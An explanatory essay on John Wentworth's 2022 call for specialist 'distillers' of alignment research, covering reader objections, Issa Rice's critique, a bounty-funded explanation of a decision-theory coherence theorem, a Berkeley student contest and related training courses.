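# John Wentworth's "Call For Distillers" and the 2022 push to explain alignment research

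## What Wentworth's "Call For Distillers" argued and how readers answered

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2022 much of it appeared outside academic journals, on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many of the posts were long and mathematical, and no editor reviewed them before publication. In early April that year John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who wrote often on both sites, published a short post called *Call For Distillers*. He argued that the field had room for people who specialise in explaining other researchers' work. A bounty, a student contest, training courses and paid writing fellowships followed, though some of these had origins that predated the post.

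"Distillation" here means a clearer explanation of existing research, with the motivation, some examples and the core intuition. (It is unrelated to the machine-learning technique of the same name, which trains one model to imitate another.) The usage comes from "Research Debt", an essay that Chris Olah and Shan Carter published in 2017 in Distill, an online journal devoted to clear explanation of machine learning. They used "research debt" for the extra effort readers must make when a field's ideas are poorly explained, and "distillation" for its opposite. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), they warned against treating explanation as polish. They wrote that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did. They also thought that academia gave such work little support. Distill was an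 attempt to provide some, but its editors put it on hiatus from 2 July 2021, for a year and perhaps indefinitely.

LessWrong users also used "distillation" more loosely. The post *Gathering thoughts on Distillation* sketches a system for condensing overlong posts and meandering comment threads, in which someone flags the material, someone writes it up, and the original writers mark whether the result represents their views. Part of the aim is to make things shorter, which Wentworth did not ask for.

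### The case for specialists

Wentworth began with a complaint about his own field, that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at putting their results in a form other people can follow. He added that even for those who are good at it, a decent intuitive explanation takes a lot of time and work, and the result stays unpublished while they write it.

His evidence was his own experience. A couple of months earlier he had posted a mathematical result about abstraction, which roughly means keeping a short summary of a thing and discarding the rest. He argued that defining the summary as information that exists redundantly in many parts of a system is equivalent to defining it as information that still matters at a distance from the system. The temperature of a gas is a fair example, since it can be measured in any corner of the container and is most of what a distant thermometer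 could register about the gas. He had the rough mathematics about two months before that post came out, and he spent the time in between working out a decent explanation. Even then he did not think the explanation was very good, and he had still not written one that conveyed why the result was interesting.

Wentworth then argued for a division of labour in which someone good at working out what another person's mathematics means intuitively, and why it matters, could take over the explaining while the researcher moves on. He did not estimate how much time this would save across the field, and one researcher's two months is weak evidence for a general claim. The saving also depends on the handover taking little of the researcher's time. If Olah and Carter were right that explaining an idea can take as much understanding as finding it, the distiller has to understand the mathematics almost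 as well as the researcher does, and may need a good deal of the researcher's time to get there. Wentworth seems to have seen this difficulty, because the skills he listed included doing most of the work of bridging the communication gap oneself, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to.

Wentworth described two jobs. One is the *independent distiller*, who explains published work without working with its author. An independent distiller supplies the motivation and intended applications, invents new examples, reduces the argument to its "key intuitive story" and shows how that story relates to the applications. Wentworth expected the supply of such people to depend on the ability to invent examples and to extract the story from a mass of mathematics. His model was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety and also started the question-and-answer site AI Safety Info.

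An *adjunct distiller* works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about and why. The job produces the same kind of explanations, but it also frees the researchers' time, lets outsiders see work in progress, and may speed up the research itself, since a good example can help someone who is still trying to prove a theorem. Wentworth thought the hard step for an adjunct was finding a researcher or team to work with. An adjunct also needs to write decent things quickly and often "without too much perfectionism". His example was Mark Xu, who had written up some of the thinking of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

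Wentworth could point to people who had distilled research well, but not to anyone who had made a career of explaining alignment research to alignment researchers. He said that Miles aimed at a more popular audience than the one Wentworth had in mind, and he believed that Xu had done the write-ups on the way to doing technical research. He called Xu's path a good strategy and expected it to be common, but he also expected that people who specialised for the long term would end up better at distilling.

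Wentworth advised would-be independent distillers to choose some research and explain it, accepting that their early attempts may not be very good. Others can easily judge the output, so a few good pieces could go straight into a grant application, for example to the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund (the latter ended when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November). For adjunct work, he recommended asking researchers, which he thought people did too rarely, and telling them plainly what they would gain. Anyone who wanted to prove themselves first could distil some of the researcher's public work, or interview the researcher about one part of it and write that up as a trial.

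### Objections in the comments

A LessWrong moderator chose the post for promotion on the site and wrote that its message was worth spreading because explaining was a way for newcomers to start contributing. Another reader noted that a job much like the adjunct's already existed under a different name. The researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when its hypotheses may all be wrong, had recently advertised it. Other commenters had doubts about the role and its name.

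One commenter disputed that distilling is a separate activity from research. Researchers also read, get confused and slowly become less confused, though they may not spend time writing up how it happened. And a person who sets out to teach a result may find a mistake in it, which is an original contribution. The commenter would have addressed the appeal to everyone. Newcomers should write the explanation that would have helped them earlier, active researchers should consider pausing to explain even if it slows their own work, people stuck on a topic should post requests or bounties, and grant-makers should be impressed by good teaching that contains nothing new.

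A second reader agreed and suspected that the idea of a separate job came from picturing alignment as a branch of mathematics, where the unit of work is a theorem that may be badly written but is hard to dispute. This reader thought much conceptual work on alignment was more like a long argument, with replies, clarifications and retractions spread over blogs, papers and talks, which made it less clear what a distiller would distill.

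The reply defended the role by suggesting that there might be a fairly large group of people who want to do alignment research but would not be good enough to do it very effectively, and who could contribute more by explaining it. This argument can hold even if research and explanation overlap as much as the critics said. It is hard to reconcile with the point about errors, though, because someone who cannot do the research is less likely to notice when it is wrong. Another reader asked whether a distiller's duties included spotting mistakes, assuming that one would want distillers to start only once there was some confidence in the original claims.

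One commenter was also puzzled that anyone needed distillers. This reader, who enjoyed mathematics but had given up on the infra-Bayesianism posts, could not see how people come up with useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. If they do have them, the simplest remedy is to write them down. Wentworth's own case suggests that this may not be so easy, since he knew his result well and still needed two months to explain it.

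A mathematician raised a related worry, that specialist explainers would excuse researchers from explaining their own work. This commenter worked in both arithmetic geometry, which expects writers to explain their work thoroughly, and enumerative geometry, where poor and incomplete explanations are standard. The laxer habit sometimes lets people move faster, but it also leaves gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of trouble later, and sometimes a critical point lies in details that nobody wrote down. The mathematician admitted that this was mainly a complaint about missing rigour, which often but not always accompanies missing explanation. The danger seems greater with independent distillers, who arrive after publication and can work only from what is on the page, than with adjuncts, who can ask the researchers.

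The most good-humoured complaint was about the word "distillation". In chemistry, distilling removes the excess and leaves something concentrated. One commenter asked readers to imagine a dense proof with almost no English in it, and then the same proof with diagrams, stories and examples, explained several times from several angles. The commenter preferred "pedagogy" because "distillation" suggests the dense version when readers need the long one. Someone else, who was looking for distillers and happy to pay them, said that ideas needed "dilution & blending". This commenter said a few sentences could often hold the core of an idea but required the reader to take steps that were too large.

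Defenders of the term "distillation" gave mostly practical reasons. They said the field needed related words for the person, the finished piece and the activity, and "pedagogy" does not readily supply all three. Pedagogy also covers matters such as how long a lecture should run before a break. Some readers liked "explainer". An objection to "science communicator" was that science communicators tend to put entertainment first and often mislead, whereas a distiller writes for researchers who will use the ideas. One reader thought the metaphor was apt enough, since a distiller removes the jargon and leaves the main ideas. The discussion did not settle the question, and "distillation" stayed in use.

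The most pessimistic comment came from someone who had rewritten a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* in livelier language for a personal blog, crediting the original author with the ideas and the structure. When the commenter described the project on a Reddit forum for academics, several respondents called it a form of stealing and said anyone who considered it was unfit for graduate study. The commenter concluded that explaining a single source in new words looks like plagiarism or laziness from a distance, even with careful citation, and advised distillers to think hard before publishing anything.

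Another reader doubted that this was generally true, arguing that academics usually like it when people try to understand their work and that a sentence at the top with a link would nearly always be enough. The Reddit story is also weak evidence. It concerned academic biology, and the commenter had first said that the essay was for "publication", which many took to mean a journal, although the hostility continued after a correction. On LessWrong, where a moderator had just recommended distilling as a way into the field, it was more likely to help a newcomer's reputation.

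Several readers suggested ways to fund explanations. One proposed quadratic funding, in which a donor's pool tops up small contributions, favouring projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so four researchers who each offer $25 would raise (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400, while one who offers $100 would raise only $100. Another reader suggested paying by karma, the forum's voting score, with larger sums for posts that reached 10, 25 and 50 points. A third thought an organisation should create a salaried post, which would bring mentors and job security. When the researcher Thomas Kwa asked which pieces most needed explaining, Wentworth gave a ranked list but declined to set bounties because he did not want the overhead. He added that the audience for distillations of his work was everyone except him, so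 other people were well placed to pay. But by 25 April he had posted a request for an explanation of one of his theorems, with a $500 bounty.

### Issa Rice's critique

The most searching response came on 25 May 2022 from Issa Rice, who had spent some time writing worked solutions to a mathematics textbook. Rice was bothered by both Wentworth's post and a later student contest, and tried to work out why. Rice described four strategies for getting more great explanations written and argued that each makes sense as the main strategy only under certain assumptions.

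Wentworth's post offered encouragement, which is enough if many people can already explain well, or could teach themselves, and only need prompting. Money works if people have the ability but lack an incentive. It can also work when few people have the ability, as long as funders can identify them. Mentorship works if some people know how to explain well and can teach others. The last strategy is to treat exposition as a science, by studying what makes an explanation good and turning the findings into techniques anyone can learn. It is the natural choice if hardly anyone knows how to explain well yet.

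Rice thought that taste matters a great deal in exposition, that basically nobody can produce good explanations reliably, and that the skill is hard to pick up alone. Under those conditions, encouragement and money would mostly produce mediocre explanations. Rice liked mentorship better because it takes the skill seriously, but thought that it would not scale and that it keeps the experts' knowledge within a small circle. Rice therefore favored treating exposition as a science as the main strategy, with encouragement, money and mentorship in support. Rice compared this to learning to write proofs. Bright school students write terrible proofs, but a university course or a few textbooks will reliably fix that. They also write terrible explanations, and there is no similar course for those, though Rice expected that one could eventually exist.

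Wentworth agreed with the critique. He replied that his call had been worth writing because it took little effort, but he did not think it addressed the main bottleneck to getting more good distillations. He added that funders should find great explainers unusually easy to identify compared with people who do great work in other fields, because explainers' output is public and even a reader with less expertise can judge it. The main trap is that a smooth explanation can leave readers believing they have understood when they have not. His test was to have them use the supposed understanding for something.

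Whether funders can pick out the few great explainers matters for the rest of Rice's argument, because if they can, paying those explainers is a sound strategy even while nobody knows how to train more. But the test Wentworth proposed takes more effort than counting votes or reading the piece once. A contributor to the same thread was also hopeful about the science of explaining, arguing that progress should take little effort because feedback on an explanation is easy to get and little is known about the craft.

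Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who studied how sciences make progress, agreed strongly with Rice. He said most of the distillations he had seen on the site, including many of his own, had been useful exercises for the writer but useless to most other people. Another reader wondered whether distillation was just teaching, which already has a body of theory. The reply was that a teacher can take questions and adjust, whereas readers of a written explanation have only the text. That makes a written explanation harder to produce, but it lets one knowledgeable person reach any number of readers.

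Rice's critique said little about what a science of exposition would do from day to day. A follow-up post, *Exposition as science*, gives a list that Rice admits is disorganised. Its most concrete item sorts mathematical examples into four kinds. For prime numbers, 7 is an obvious example and 12 is an obvious non-example; 2 is a surprising example because it is even, and 91 is a surprising non-example because it looks prime but equals 7 × 13. In Rice's experience, most textbooks give only the obvious examples and sometimes a surprising non-example, but a writer who keeps all four kinds in mind can at least decide which to leave out.

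Other items work on a larger scale. Sheldon Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right* delays determinants as long as possible, which meant reworking the proofs of many results. Rice considers such changes of perspective more important than any local technique. In the genre of "discovery fiction", the writer invents a story of how someone might have arrived at an idea. Rice also wanted writers to agree on outlines before drafting whole books, and to model explicitly what the reader understands at each point, including nearby misunderstandings.

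There is little evidence that any of this produces better explanations. Rice's own trial was the solutions project, a blog on Terence Tao's *Analysis I* that began in March 2020 and covered about a third of the exercises before Rice moved on to other work. It made several easy improvements on the usual solutions manual, such as a section on how to think about each exercise, alternative proofs and a paid independent review. Rice judged the explanations good, but no better than those available in several other places. Rice also returned to the doubt that Wentworth's commenters had raised, saying that finding a new perspective on a subject might be a job for explainers, researchers or both, and was not sure that the two differed much.

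## One request for a distillation, from theorem to finished explanation

On 25 April 2022, nearly three weeks after his call, Wentworth tried the division of labour on his own work. He posted *[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, a short mathematical argument with no examples or motivation, and hoped someone else would write a clearer version. He described it as an experiment with a new kind of post, prompted by the large response to *Call For Distillers*. He put up no money himself but promised to link to any bounty a reader offered, and a reader named Jacob offered $500. Ten days later Thomas Kwa published an explanation. He also reported how long it had taken, which makes it possible to estimate how much of Wentworth's time the arrangement saved.

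### The theorem

The theorem concerns an agent that does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. In each world, each option yields some utility, a number measuring how well the agent achieves its goal. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better in one world without doing worse in another. This requirement is weak and does not involve probability. Wentworth's result is that an agent that meets it still acts as if it assigned probabilities to the worlds and updated them on its observations as probability theory prescribes.

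The first step is a standard one. If an option A is Pareto-optimal, there are weights P(X), one for each world X, such that A maximises the weighted sum of utilities

Σ P(X) · u(A, X).

Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so one can scale them to add up to 1. They then behave like probabilities, and the sum is an expected utility. The same math applies to an agent that wants several resources in a single world. In that case, Wentworth suggests setting the weight on money to 1, which turns the other weights into prices.

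This step requires the set of achievable utilities to be convex, which Wentworth did not state. Convexity means that any blend of two achievable results is also achievable. Suppose there are two worlds and three options, with utilities (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The third option is Pareto-optimal, since neither of the others matches it in both worlds. But no weights make it the best choice, because one world must have at least half the weight, and the option that gives 3 in that world has a weighted utility of at least 1.5, compared with 1 for the third. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the first two options, it gets 1.5 on average in each world, so (1, 1) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

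An earlier LessWrong post, *A fungibility theorem*, proves the weighted-sum result geometrically. When the achievable set is convex, one can draw a flat boundary through the Pareto-optimal point that separates everything achievable from everything better in all worlds, and the boundary's tilt gives the weights. The post's theorem allows some weights to be zero, whereas Wentworth wrote that they are positive. The difference matters later in his argument, because an observation that occurs only in zero-weight worlds has probability zero, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Positive weights always exist when there are finitely many options and one can randomise among them.

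The second step brings in partial information. The agent now sees an observation, f(X), which depends on the world but may not identify it, and it plans an action for each observation it might receive. Take one possible observation, o. Changing the action planned for o makes a difference only in the worlds that would produce o. Every other term in the sum stays the same, so the agent can ignore those terms when it makes this part of the plan. What remains is the sum of P(X) · u(a, X) over the worlds where f(X) = o, and this equals

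P(f(X) = o) · E[u(a, X) | f(X) = o].

The first factor is the total weight of the worlds that produce o. It is positive and does not depend on the action, so the best action maximises the second factor, the expected utility conditional on seeing o.

Suppose two worlds, with weights 0.4 and 0.1, produce the observation "high", and the remaining weight of 0.5 is on worlds that produce "low". Action a yields 1 in the first "high" world and 0 in the second, while action b yields 0 and 3. The weighted sums are 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.4 for a and 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for b. Dividing these by 0.5, the probability of "high", gives conditional expectations of 0.8 and 0.6. Action a ranks higher by both measures. Whatever the agent plans to do after "low" adds the same amount to both totals.

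Wentworth had left the weights out of some of the sums in his request. A reader who was planning to attempt the distillation asked whether the omission was deliberate, and it was not. With the same numbers but no weights, a would score 1 and b would score 3, so the agent would choose the wrong action. Commenters on the original call had wondered whether distillers should look for mistakes, and this reader found one before starting to write.

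Wentworth stated the result for many decisions, each with its own information. The argument applies to each decision in turn while the others stay fixed, since a plan cannot be optimal if changing one action would improve it. But a plan that no single change would improve may still not be optimal. Suppose two friends who cannot reach each other both go to the café, though both would rather have met at the library. Each choice is the best response to the other, since neither friend gains by switching alone, but they would be better off if both switched.

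He also assumed that actions do not change the information available to other decisions, and that acting on an observation has no effect in worlds where that observation does not occur. He could relax the first assumption by letting later observations depend on earlier actions. The second fails in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction. Wentworth thought functional decision theory could deal with such cases. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning appears.

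### Kwa's explanation

Kwa began with an excellent poker player who has never studied probability and is deciding what to do if the opponent raises. The player considers only the worlds in which the opponent would raise, judges that the opponent is bluffing in most of them, and decides to call. The player is maximising a conditional expectation without knowing the term. The example is good because it makes ignoring the irrelevant worlds feel natural before the reader meets the algebra.

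Kwa then split the argument into three steps. The first derives the weights from Pareto optimality, and the second derives conditional expectations from the weights. The third, which Kwa labelled more speculative, deals with why it matters that there are several decisions. Kwa noted that although the weights from the first step add up to 1, nothing in the argument ties them to how often anything happens. Kwa relied on a "well-known result in economics" for the weighted-sum result.

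For the second step, Kwa imagined someone in Berkeley who likes Korean food and has to pick a restaurant from names and Yelp ratings alone. This person makes a table with a row for each possible set of ratings and enters the restaurant to choose in each case. The rule might be to add 0.2 stars to Korean restaurants and take the highest score, which would select Sushinista at 4.8 over Mad Seoul at 4.5, but Kimchi Garden at 4.3 over Great China at 4.4. While filling in one row, the person can ignore every world that would have produced different ratings. Wentworth's notation also shows this, but it is easier to see in a table.

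The third step came out of an exchange in the comments under the request, where Kwa told Wentworth he could not see why the theorem needed more than one decision. Wentworth conceded that his first answer "wasn't very good" and tried again. With one decision, he said, one can describe the agent equally well as having preferences about its observations, without mentioning the world behind them. With many decisions that draw on different information, describing the observations may take more space than describing the world. If a world takes 10 bits to specify and three observers receive 4 bits each, listing what they saw takes 12 bits, so modeling the agent as caring about the world gives a shorter description.

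Wentworth's other point was that the claim has more content when there are many decisions, though he had not yet found an example to prove it. A single decision rule is compatible with almost anything, since someone who always picks the lowest-rated restaurant may just like bad food. Kwa's explanation illustrates the idea with an agent that picks the highest-rated restaurant on Grubhub and the lowest-rated one on Yelp. One could still invent an excuse for this, such as a taste for places with good delivery food and terrible service. But with enough such inconsistencies, there may be no property of restaurants that the agent could be pursuing.

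It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Kwa estimated that a counting argument guarantees such a case only when the number of decisions reaches the number of bits in the world divided by the number of bits in each observation. For our universe that would be about 10¹²⁵ decisions, or fewer if the agent can observe only a small part of it. Kwa had tried an earlier version of the argument in the comments, and Wentworth replied that it was right qualitatively but that he had not checked the mathematics. That left the checking to Kwa, the distiller, who later marked the numbers as wrong.

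### Wentworth's own version

On 29 May, a little over three weeks after Kwa's explanation appeared, Wentworth published *Distributed Decisions*, which explains some of the same material in prose. He contrasted a person, whose observations feed one central picture of the world, with a company, where a cashier and a marketing editor act on different information and pass on little of it. His main example was an evening with friends who want to watch *10 Things I Hate About You*. Wentworth checks Netflix while a friend searches their parents' DVDs. The friend finds nothing and, not knowing that Wentworth has already looked, checks Netflix too.

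A single person would check Netflix twice only if they had forgotten something, but the friends may sensibly do so because waiting for a message could take longer than looking. Wentworth concluded that each friend still maximises expected utility given what they know, although the group does not resemble a single reasoner who updates one set of beliefs. Someone who knows that the film is not on Netflix can ignore all the worlds in which it is. The post covers this whole second step in about a paragraph.

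The film example shows from the start why anyone would want a theory of separate decisions, the part of the request that had puzzled Kwa. Kwa's restaurant example does this less well, but Kwa's explanation is the better guide to the proof. For the mathematics, Wentworth referred his readers to another post and to a "more dense version", apparently Kwa's explanation and the original request. At one count, Wentworth's post had 66 points on LessWrong, compared with 24 for Kwa's and 22 for the request, but he already had a following and his post also contained new ideas.

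Those ideas concerned what counts as a resource. If one station on an assembly line in Shenzhen starts to cost 10 cents more per item, a cashier in New York has to charge about 10 cents more, but doesn't need to know anything else about the station. Wentworth suggested that resources are roughly the small summaries, such as money spent and items made, through which distant decisions affect one another. One reader replied with a careful summary and a list of confusions, including that a resource seems to be something you can use up, whereas the summaries in Wentworth's theory are supposed to survive at a distance. Wentworth answered that he shared most of the confusions. A distiller could not have removed them by explaining the post better, because the ideas were unfinished.

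### The time it took and the unjudged bounty

Before setting a price, Jacob asked Wentworth how long the explanation would take him. Wentworth said about a full day, though he might have written the post in three or four hours if the idea had come up in conversation and he had slept on it.

Kwa needed about three days, only two or three hours of which went on understanding the mathematics. Kwa also sent Wentworth several drafts and talked to him several times, which Kwa thought took about two hours of Wentworth's time. At eight hours a day, the arrangement saved Wentworth perhaps six hours and took Kwa 24. By Wentworth's faster estimate, it saved him an hour or two. These figures are rough, and a practised distiller might have been quicker. They also leave out the time Wentworth spent on his own version a month later, though he may well have written that anyway to include the new material.

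The trade could still be worthwhile if Wentworth's hours were much scarcer than Kwa's, or if Kwa learned a lot from the exercise. One worry about specialist explainers was that they would need to understand the research almost as well as its author. Kwa reached that understanding quickly, but the argument was only a few paragraphs long, and a theory such as infra-Bayesianism would take far more study. The drafts and conversations were also closer to the adjunct role than to independent distillation, and they gave Kwa the third step, which Kwa could not have got from the published argument alone.

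Kwa was not satisfied with the result. The original point now seemed fairly obvious, and Kwa had used too many words to make it, though Kwa thought Wentworth might see more depth in the interpretation. Kwa concluded that other researchers would make better subjects, since Wentworth already wrote well and often by the standards of the field. Kwa suggested Paul Christiano's blog posts, which were famously opaque and had been explained successfully before. The most relevant academic papers might be better still. Many of the most valuable distillations would probably come from talking to researchers about things they were too busy to write down. These conclusions are sensible, although Kwa was generalising from one theorem that had come to seem shallow.

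If Jacob had paid, Kwa would have earned about $21 an hour, because Jacob had based the price on Wentworth's estimate of how fast Wentworth himself could work. Jacob had first proposed to pay anyone who, in Wentworth's opinion, had done a fine job. Wentworth declined to judge, saying that having to do so was the main reason he had not offered a bounty himself. He told Jacob to read the distillation and see whether he understood it, and said that he probably did if the title of the request now made sense as a description of the idea.

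Jacob spent two hours on the two posts and gave up. He had tried to form his own interpretation of the original and then decide whether Kwa had captured it, a harder task than the one Wentworth suggested. This approach guards against the false sense of understanding that Wentworth warned of in his reply to Rice. But it requires the judge to understand the original without help, and the bounty existed because that was difficult. Rice's condition for paying scarce explainers was that funders can identify them. That looks hard to meet, given that a willing funder could not assess a single short piece.

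Jacob apologised to both writers and said he would still pay if someone else he trusted vouched for Kwa's version. Wentworth was the obvious candidate, and he apparently liked it enough to refer his readers to it a few weeks later. But nobody vouched for it in the thread, and there is no public record that Jacob paid.

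## The student contest, the training courses and the quality of what was written

Jacob's bounty drew one entry, which he felt unable to judge. A student contest that opened two days before Wentworth's request drew 48 entries and had five judges, who all worked on alignment. Its organiser belonged to EA UC Berkeley, a student group devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. The idea for the contest came from Wentworth's call.

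### The Berkeley contest

The organiser seems to have cared more about finding people than about getting texts explained. *Calling for Student Submissions*, the announcement of 23 April 2022, listed recruiting computer science students who had never heard of alignment as the contest's first benefit. It listed useful explanations last, as something the contest might "potentially" produce. When a reader asked whether self-taught and independent researchers could enter, the organiser said no, because the contest was meant to help university groups grow.

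Entrants chose any piece of writing on AI safety, said which parts they meant to explain, and wrote a clearer version with a new example or application. They could also propose a solution to the problem it discussed. The organiser recommended a reading list and warned that judges might not find other texts convoluted enough to need explaining. One item on the list was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, on how a trained model could come to pursue goals of its own. A LessWrong commenter considered it one of the most valuable distillations in the field because it set out ideas that many researchers already used. A newcomer who replied had found every sentence heavy on a first reading, so a text that distils ideas for specialists can evidently still need explaining to other readers.

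An early commenter worried that an entry could seem good while containing misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. The organiser expected to find at least one judge who worked on alignment full-time, and all five judges turned out to be active in the field. Two judges scored each entry, so each judge read about 19. They marked depth of understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility. They also gave a rating out of 10 without regard to these criteria, and could add as many points as they liked for an "X-factor" that the criteria didn't cover. The announcement had also listed rigour, but the organiser did not mention it in a later account of the scoring.

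The organiser divided each score by that judge's average to adjust for strict and lenient judges. A 50 from a judge who averaged 40 and a 25 from a judge who averaged 20 would both become 1.25. The method does not correct for differences in how widely judges spread their scores. A judge who averages 40 and never goes above 44 cannot give any entry an adjusted score above 1.1. The method also treats a judge who happens to receive a strong batch of entries as if that judge were lenient.

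Nineteen entries scored above average with both of their judges. If the judges had scored at random, with half of each judge's scores above average, one would expect about 12. So the judges probably agreed to some extent about which entries were good. The organiser then ranked the adjusted scores of those 19 entries, added each entry's two ranks, and gave the prizes to the entries with the lowest totals. Adding ranks limits how much a huge X-factor bonus from one judge can help an entry. The organiser also looked at entries whose judges disagreed. One received $500, though its recorded scores turned out to contain an error.

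The results came out in late July. There were 17 prizes worth $9,000 in total: $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, six of $500 and nine of $250. Second place went to Gabriel Wu of Harvard, who explained a paper on universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that can make an image classifier mislabel most of the pictures they're applied to.

Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won with an explanation of Wentworth's work on selection theorems, which are results about what kinds of agent to expect in an environment that keeps some and eliminates others. Khoja imagined testing prototypes of a floor-mopping robot. Robot A represents the room as an array of pixels, and its goal shifts with the current state of the room. Robot B has steadier goals and cleans better, so after many rounds of testing the surviving designs will look more like B. Robot C can only produce instructions in English,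 and stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop". The example gives a beginner a concrete idea of an agent's "type signature", which covers the agent's parts, the kinds of data they handle and how they connect to the world.

One reader called this the best-written contest entry they had seen but thought some technical points were slightly wrong. Khoja had written that B's goals did not depend on the state of the room. The reader argued that B probably does have a function that assigns a number to each state of the room, and tries to increase that number, whereas A has no such function. Another reader defended Khoja's wording, saying that A's goal changes with the room while B's stays fixed. The early commenter had feared something close to this, but the first reader thought the examples still conveyed the right intuition.

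### Whether the contest worked

The organiser counted 165 expressions of interest, and the 48 entries came from 26 universities. Berkeley accounted for 30 of the expressions of interest but only five of the entries, even though the organiser had hired two students there to advertise. Flyers worked well, but a table on campus did not, probably because students were busy revising for exams.

The organiser estimated that running the contest took 60 to 80 hours of their own time and about 70 hours of other people's, for a total of 130 to 150 hours, or roughly three hours per entry. Prize money came to about $190 per entry. The estimate leaves out the entrants' own time, which was probably greater than the time spent running the contest. Kwa had needed three days to explain a few paragraphs, and if the average entry took only one eight-hour day, the 48 entries took 384 hours.

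The organiser thought the effort worthwhile if it led a few more people into AI safety careers, and saw some signs that it would. Most of the Berkeley entrants had never dealt with the student group. One of them won $500, and a couple of the newcomers later joined its reading groups or social events. People planning other events had asked for the winners' details. The organiser also asked Wentworth for feedback, and reported that the winner was at about the right level for MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. The organiser took this as a sign that the contest could identify talent to some degree, but it was one person's judgement, based on an essay about Wentworth's own research.

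The impact estimate has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the entrants would have done without the contest. This is normal for the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 training and career programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. It recommended comparing people just above the admission cut-off with those just below it, who are probably about as able. The audit did not cover the Berkeley contest, but the contest's organiser could have made a similar comparison using the ranked scores.

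With 17 winners, such a comparison would detect only a very large effect. It would also measure the effect of winning, whereas the organiser hoped that entering would draw people in. Comparing entrants with the hundred or more people who expressed interest but never submitted anything would test that more directly, though those who finished an essay were probably keener from the start.

The audit also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on Wentworth's opinion of the winner. A senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers had initially rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average".

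### Distillation as training

MATS was using distillation to select researchers before Wentworth's call. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran a six-week trial of the programme, with Hubinger as the only mentor. It recruited people who had done well in an introductory course on AI safety and paid them for 10 hours of work a week. They read Hubinger's reading list, then each wrote a "distillation and expansion" of a piece of research he had selected. The organisers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these that December, and Hubinger would use them to decide who went on to two months of original research.

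This is a sensible way to test whether people have understood something, but a piece written to show Hubinger what the writer had grasped may not be much use to other readers, such as newcomers, who need an explanation that assumes less. Distillation remained part of MATS in 2022, when Wentworth led a workshop on it. In an alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. However, fewer than half of the alumni responded, and the figure is for the programme as a whole, so it doesn't show what the distillation exercises contributed.

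The Distillation for Alignment Practicum was a course in distillation itself. Its organisers, Jonas and Callum McDougall, started work on it around the time of Wentworth's call and announced it on 18 August 2022. Callum McDougall was apparently the Cambridge student of that name who had won $500 in the Berkeley contest. Jonas thanked Wentworth for telling them to rebuild the course from scratch, but did not say what had been wrong with the first version.

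The practicum was to last six weeks from mid-September. In the first week, participants would discuss why distillations are valuable and how to assess one. In the second, they would study the working habits of successful writers in AI safety and effective altruism, and what made influential papers in other technical fields compelling. By then, each participant should have a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful and which techniques would achieve it. The third week would cover how to understand the source material, including how to survey the literature and break down a difficult concept. Participants would have a basic version of their own distillation by the end of the fourth week and a full post by the end of the fifth. In the last week, they would review how well their ideas had worked and consider how to distil research for a living.

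This course came closest of the 2022 efforts to Rice's proposal to treat exposition as a science. But each participant would test a hypothesis on only one piece of writing, which is a weak test. One prospective applicant thought the course began too theoretically and suggested that participants write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. That would at least have given them two attempts to compare.

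Another reader could not tell what the organisers meant by distillation. The organisers' suggested projects included explaining how chaos theory is relevant to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), mapping the possible routes to human-level AI, and rewriting alignment problems for government officials. The reader thought this stretched the word to cover any research whose author tries to write clearly. The reply defined a distillation as work that "takes existing research and reinterprets it in a new light", and expressed low confidence in the categories.

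The organisers wanted three to five groups of three or four people for the trial run, or 9 to 20 participants in total. They do not appear to have published any results.

### Distillers or distillations

By that summer Wentworth's idea had spread beyond alignment. On 3 August 2022 Julian Hazell's *Another call for EA distillers* proposed a similar job for effective altruism as a whole. Hazell argued that new papers and posts came out faster than anyone could read them, so someone should summarise the most important ones soon after publication, perhaps in one or two pages with a section on why the work matters. Audio and video versions would help people who were tired of reading. Since most organisations in the movement were too small to employ their own distiller, Hazell favoured an independent person or a new organisation that served everyone.

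One commenter offered $10 or $20 for a summary of one or two paragraphs. Hazell preferred to see someone get really good at distilling, and thought bounties would be burdensome because someone would have to define and judge success. Another commenter doubted that such specialists would keep distilling, arguing that good distillers need much the same skills as good researchers, so most of them will choose research, which has more status. This commenter thought newcomers could still write decent explanations, and that a senior researcher could check one for errors in much less time than it would take to write. Hazell replied that the skills overlapped only partly, since many excellent academics struggle to explain their ideas simply.

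A review comment later posted under *Call For Distillers* reported a wave of distillation projects since the call. The reviewer was unsure how much Wentworth had caused it, since the community seemed ready for one anyway. Some results were great, but many were "kinda meh", and the reviewer now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer's explanation was that good distillation takes a lot of skill, but people naturally write up a text while trying to understand it, and most of them are beginners. The reviewer had sometimes encouraged this and still thought it reasonable for each writer, though together these write-ups made good distillations harder to find. The reviewer added that Wentworth had asked for distill*ers*, and that contests and training exercises do not automatically produce them.

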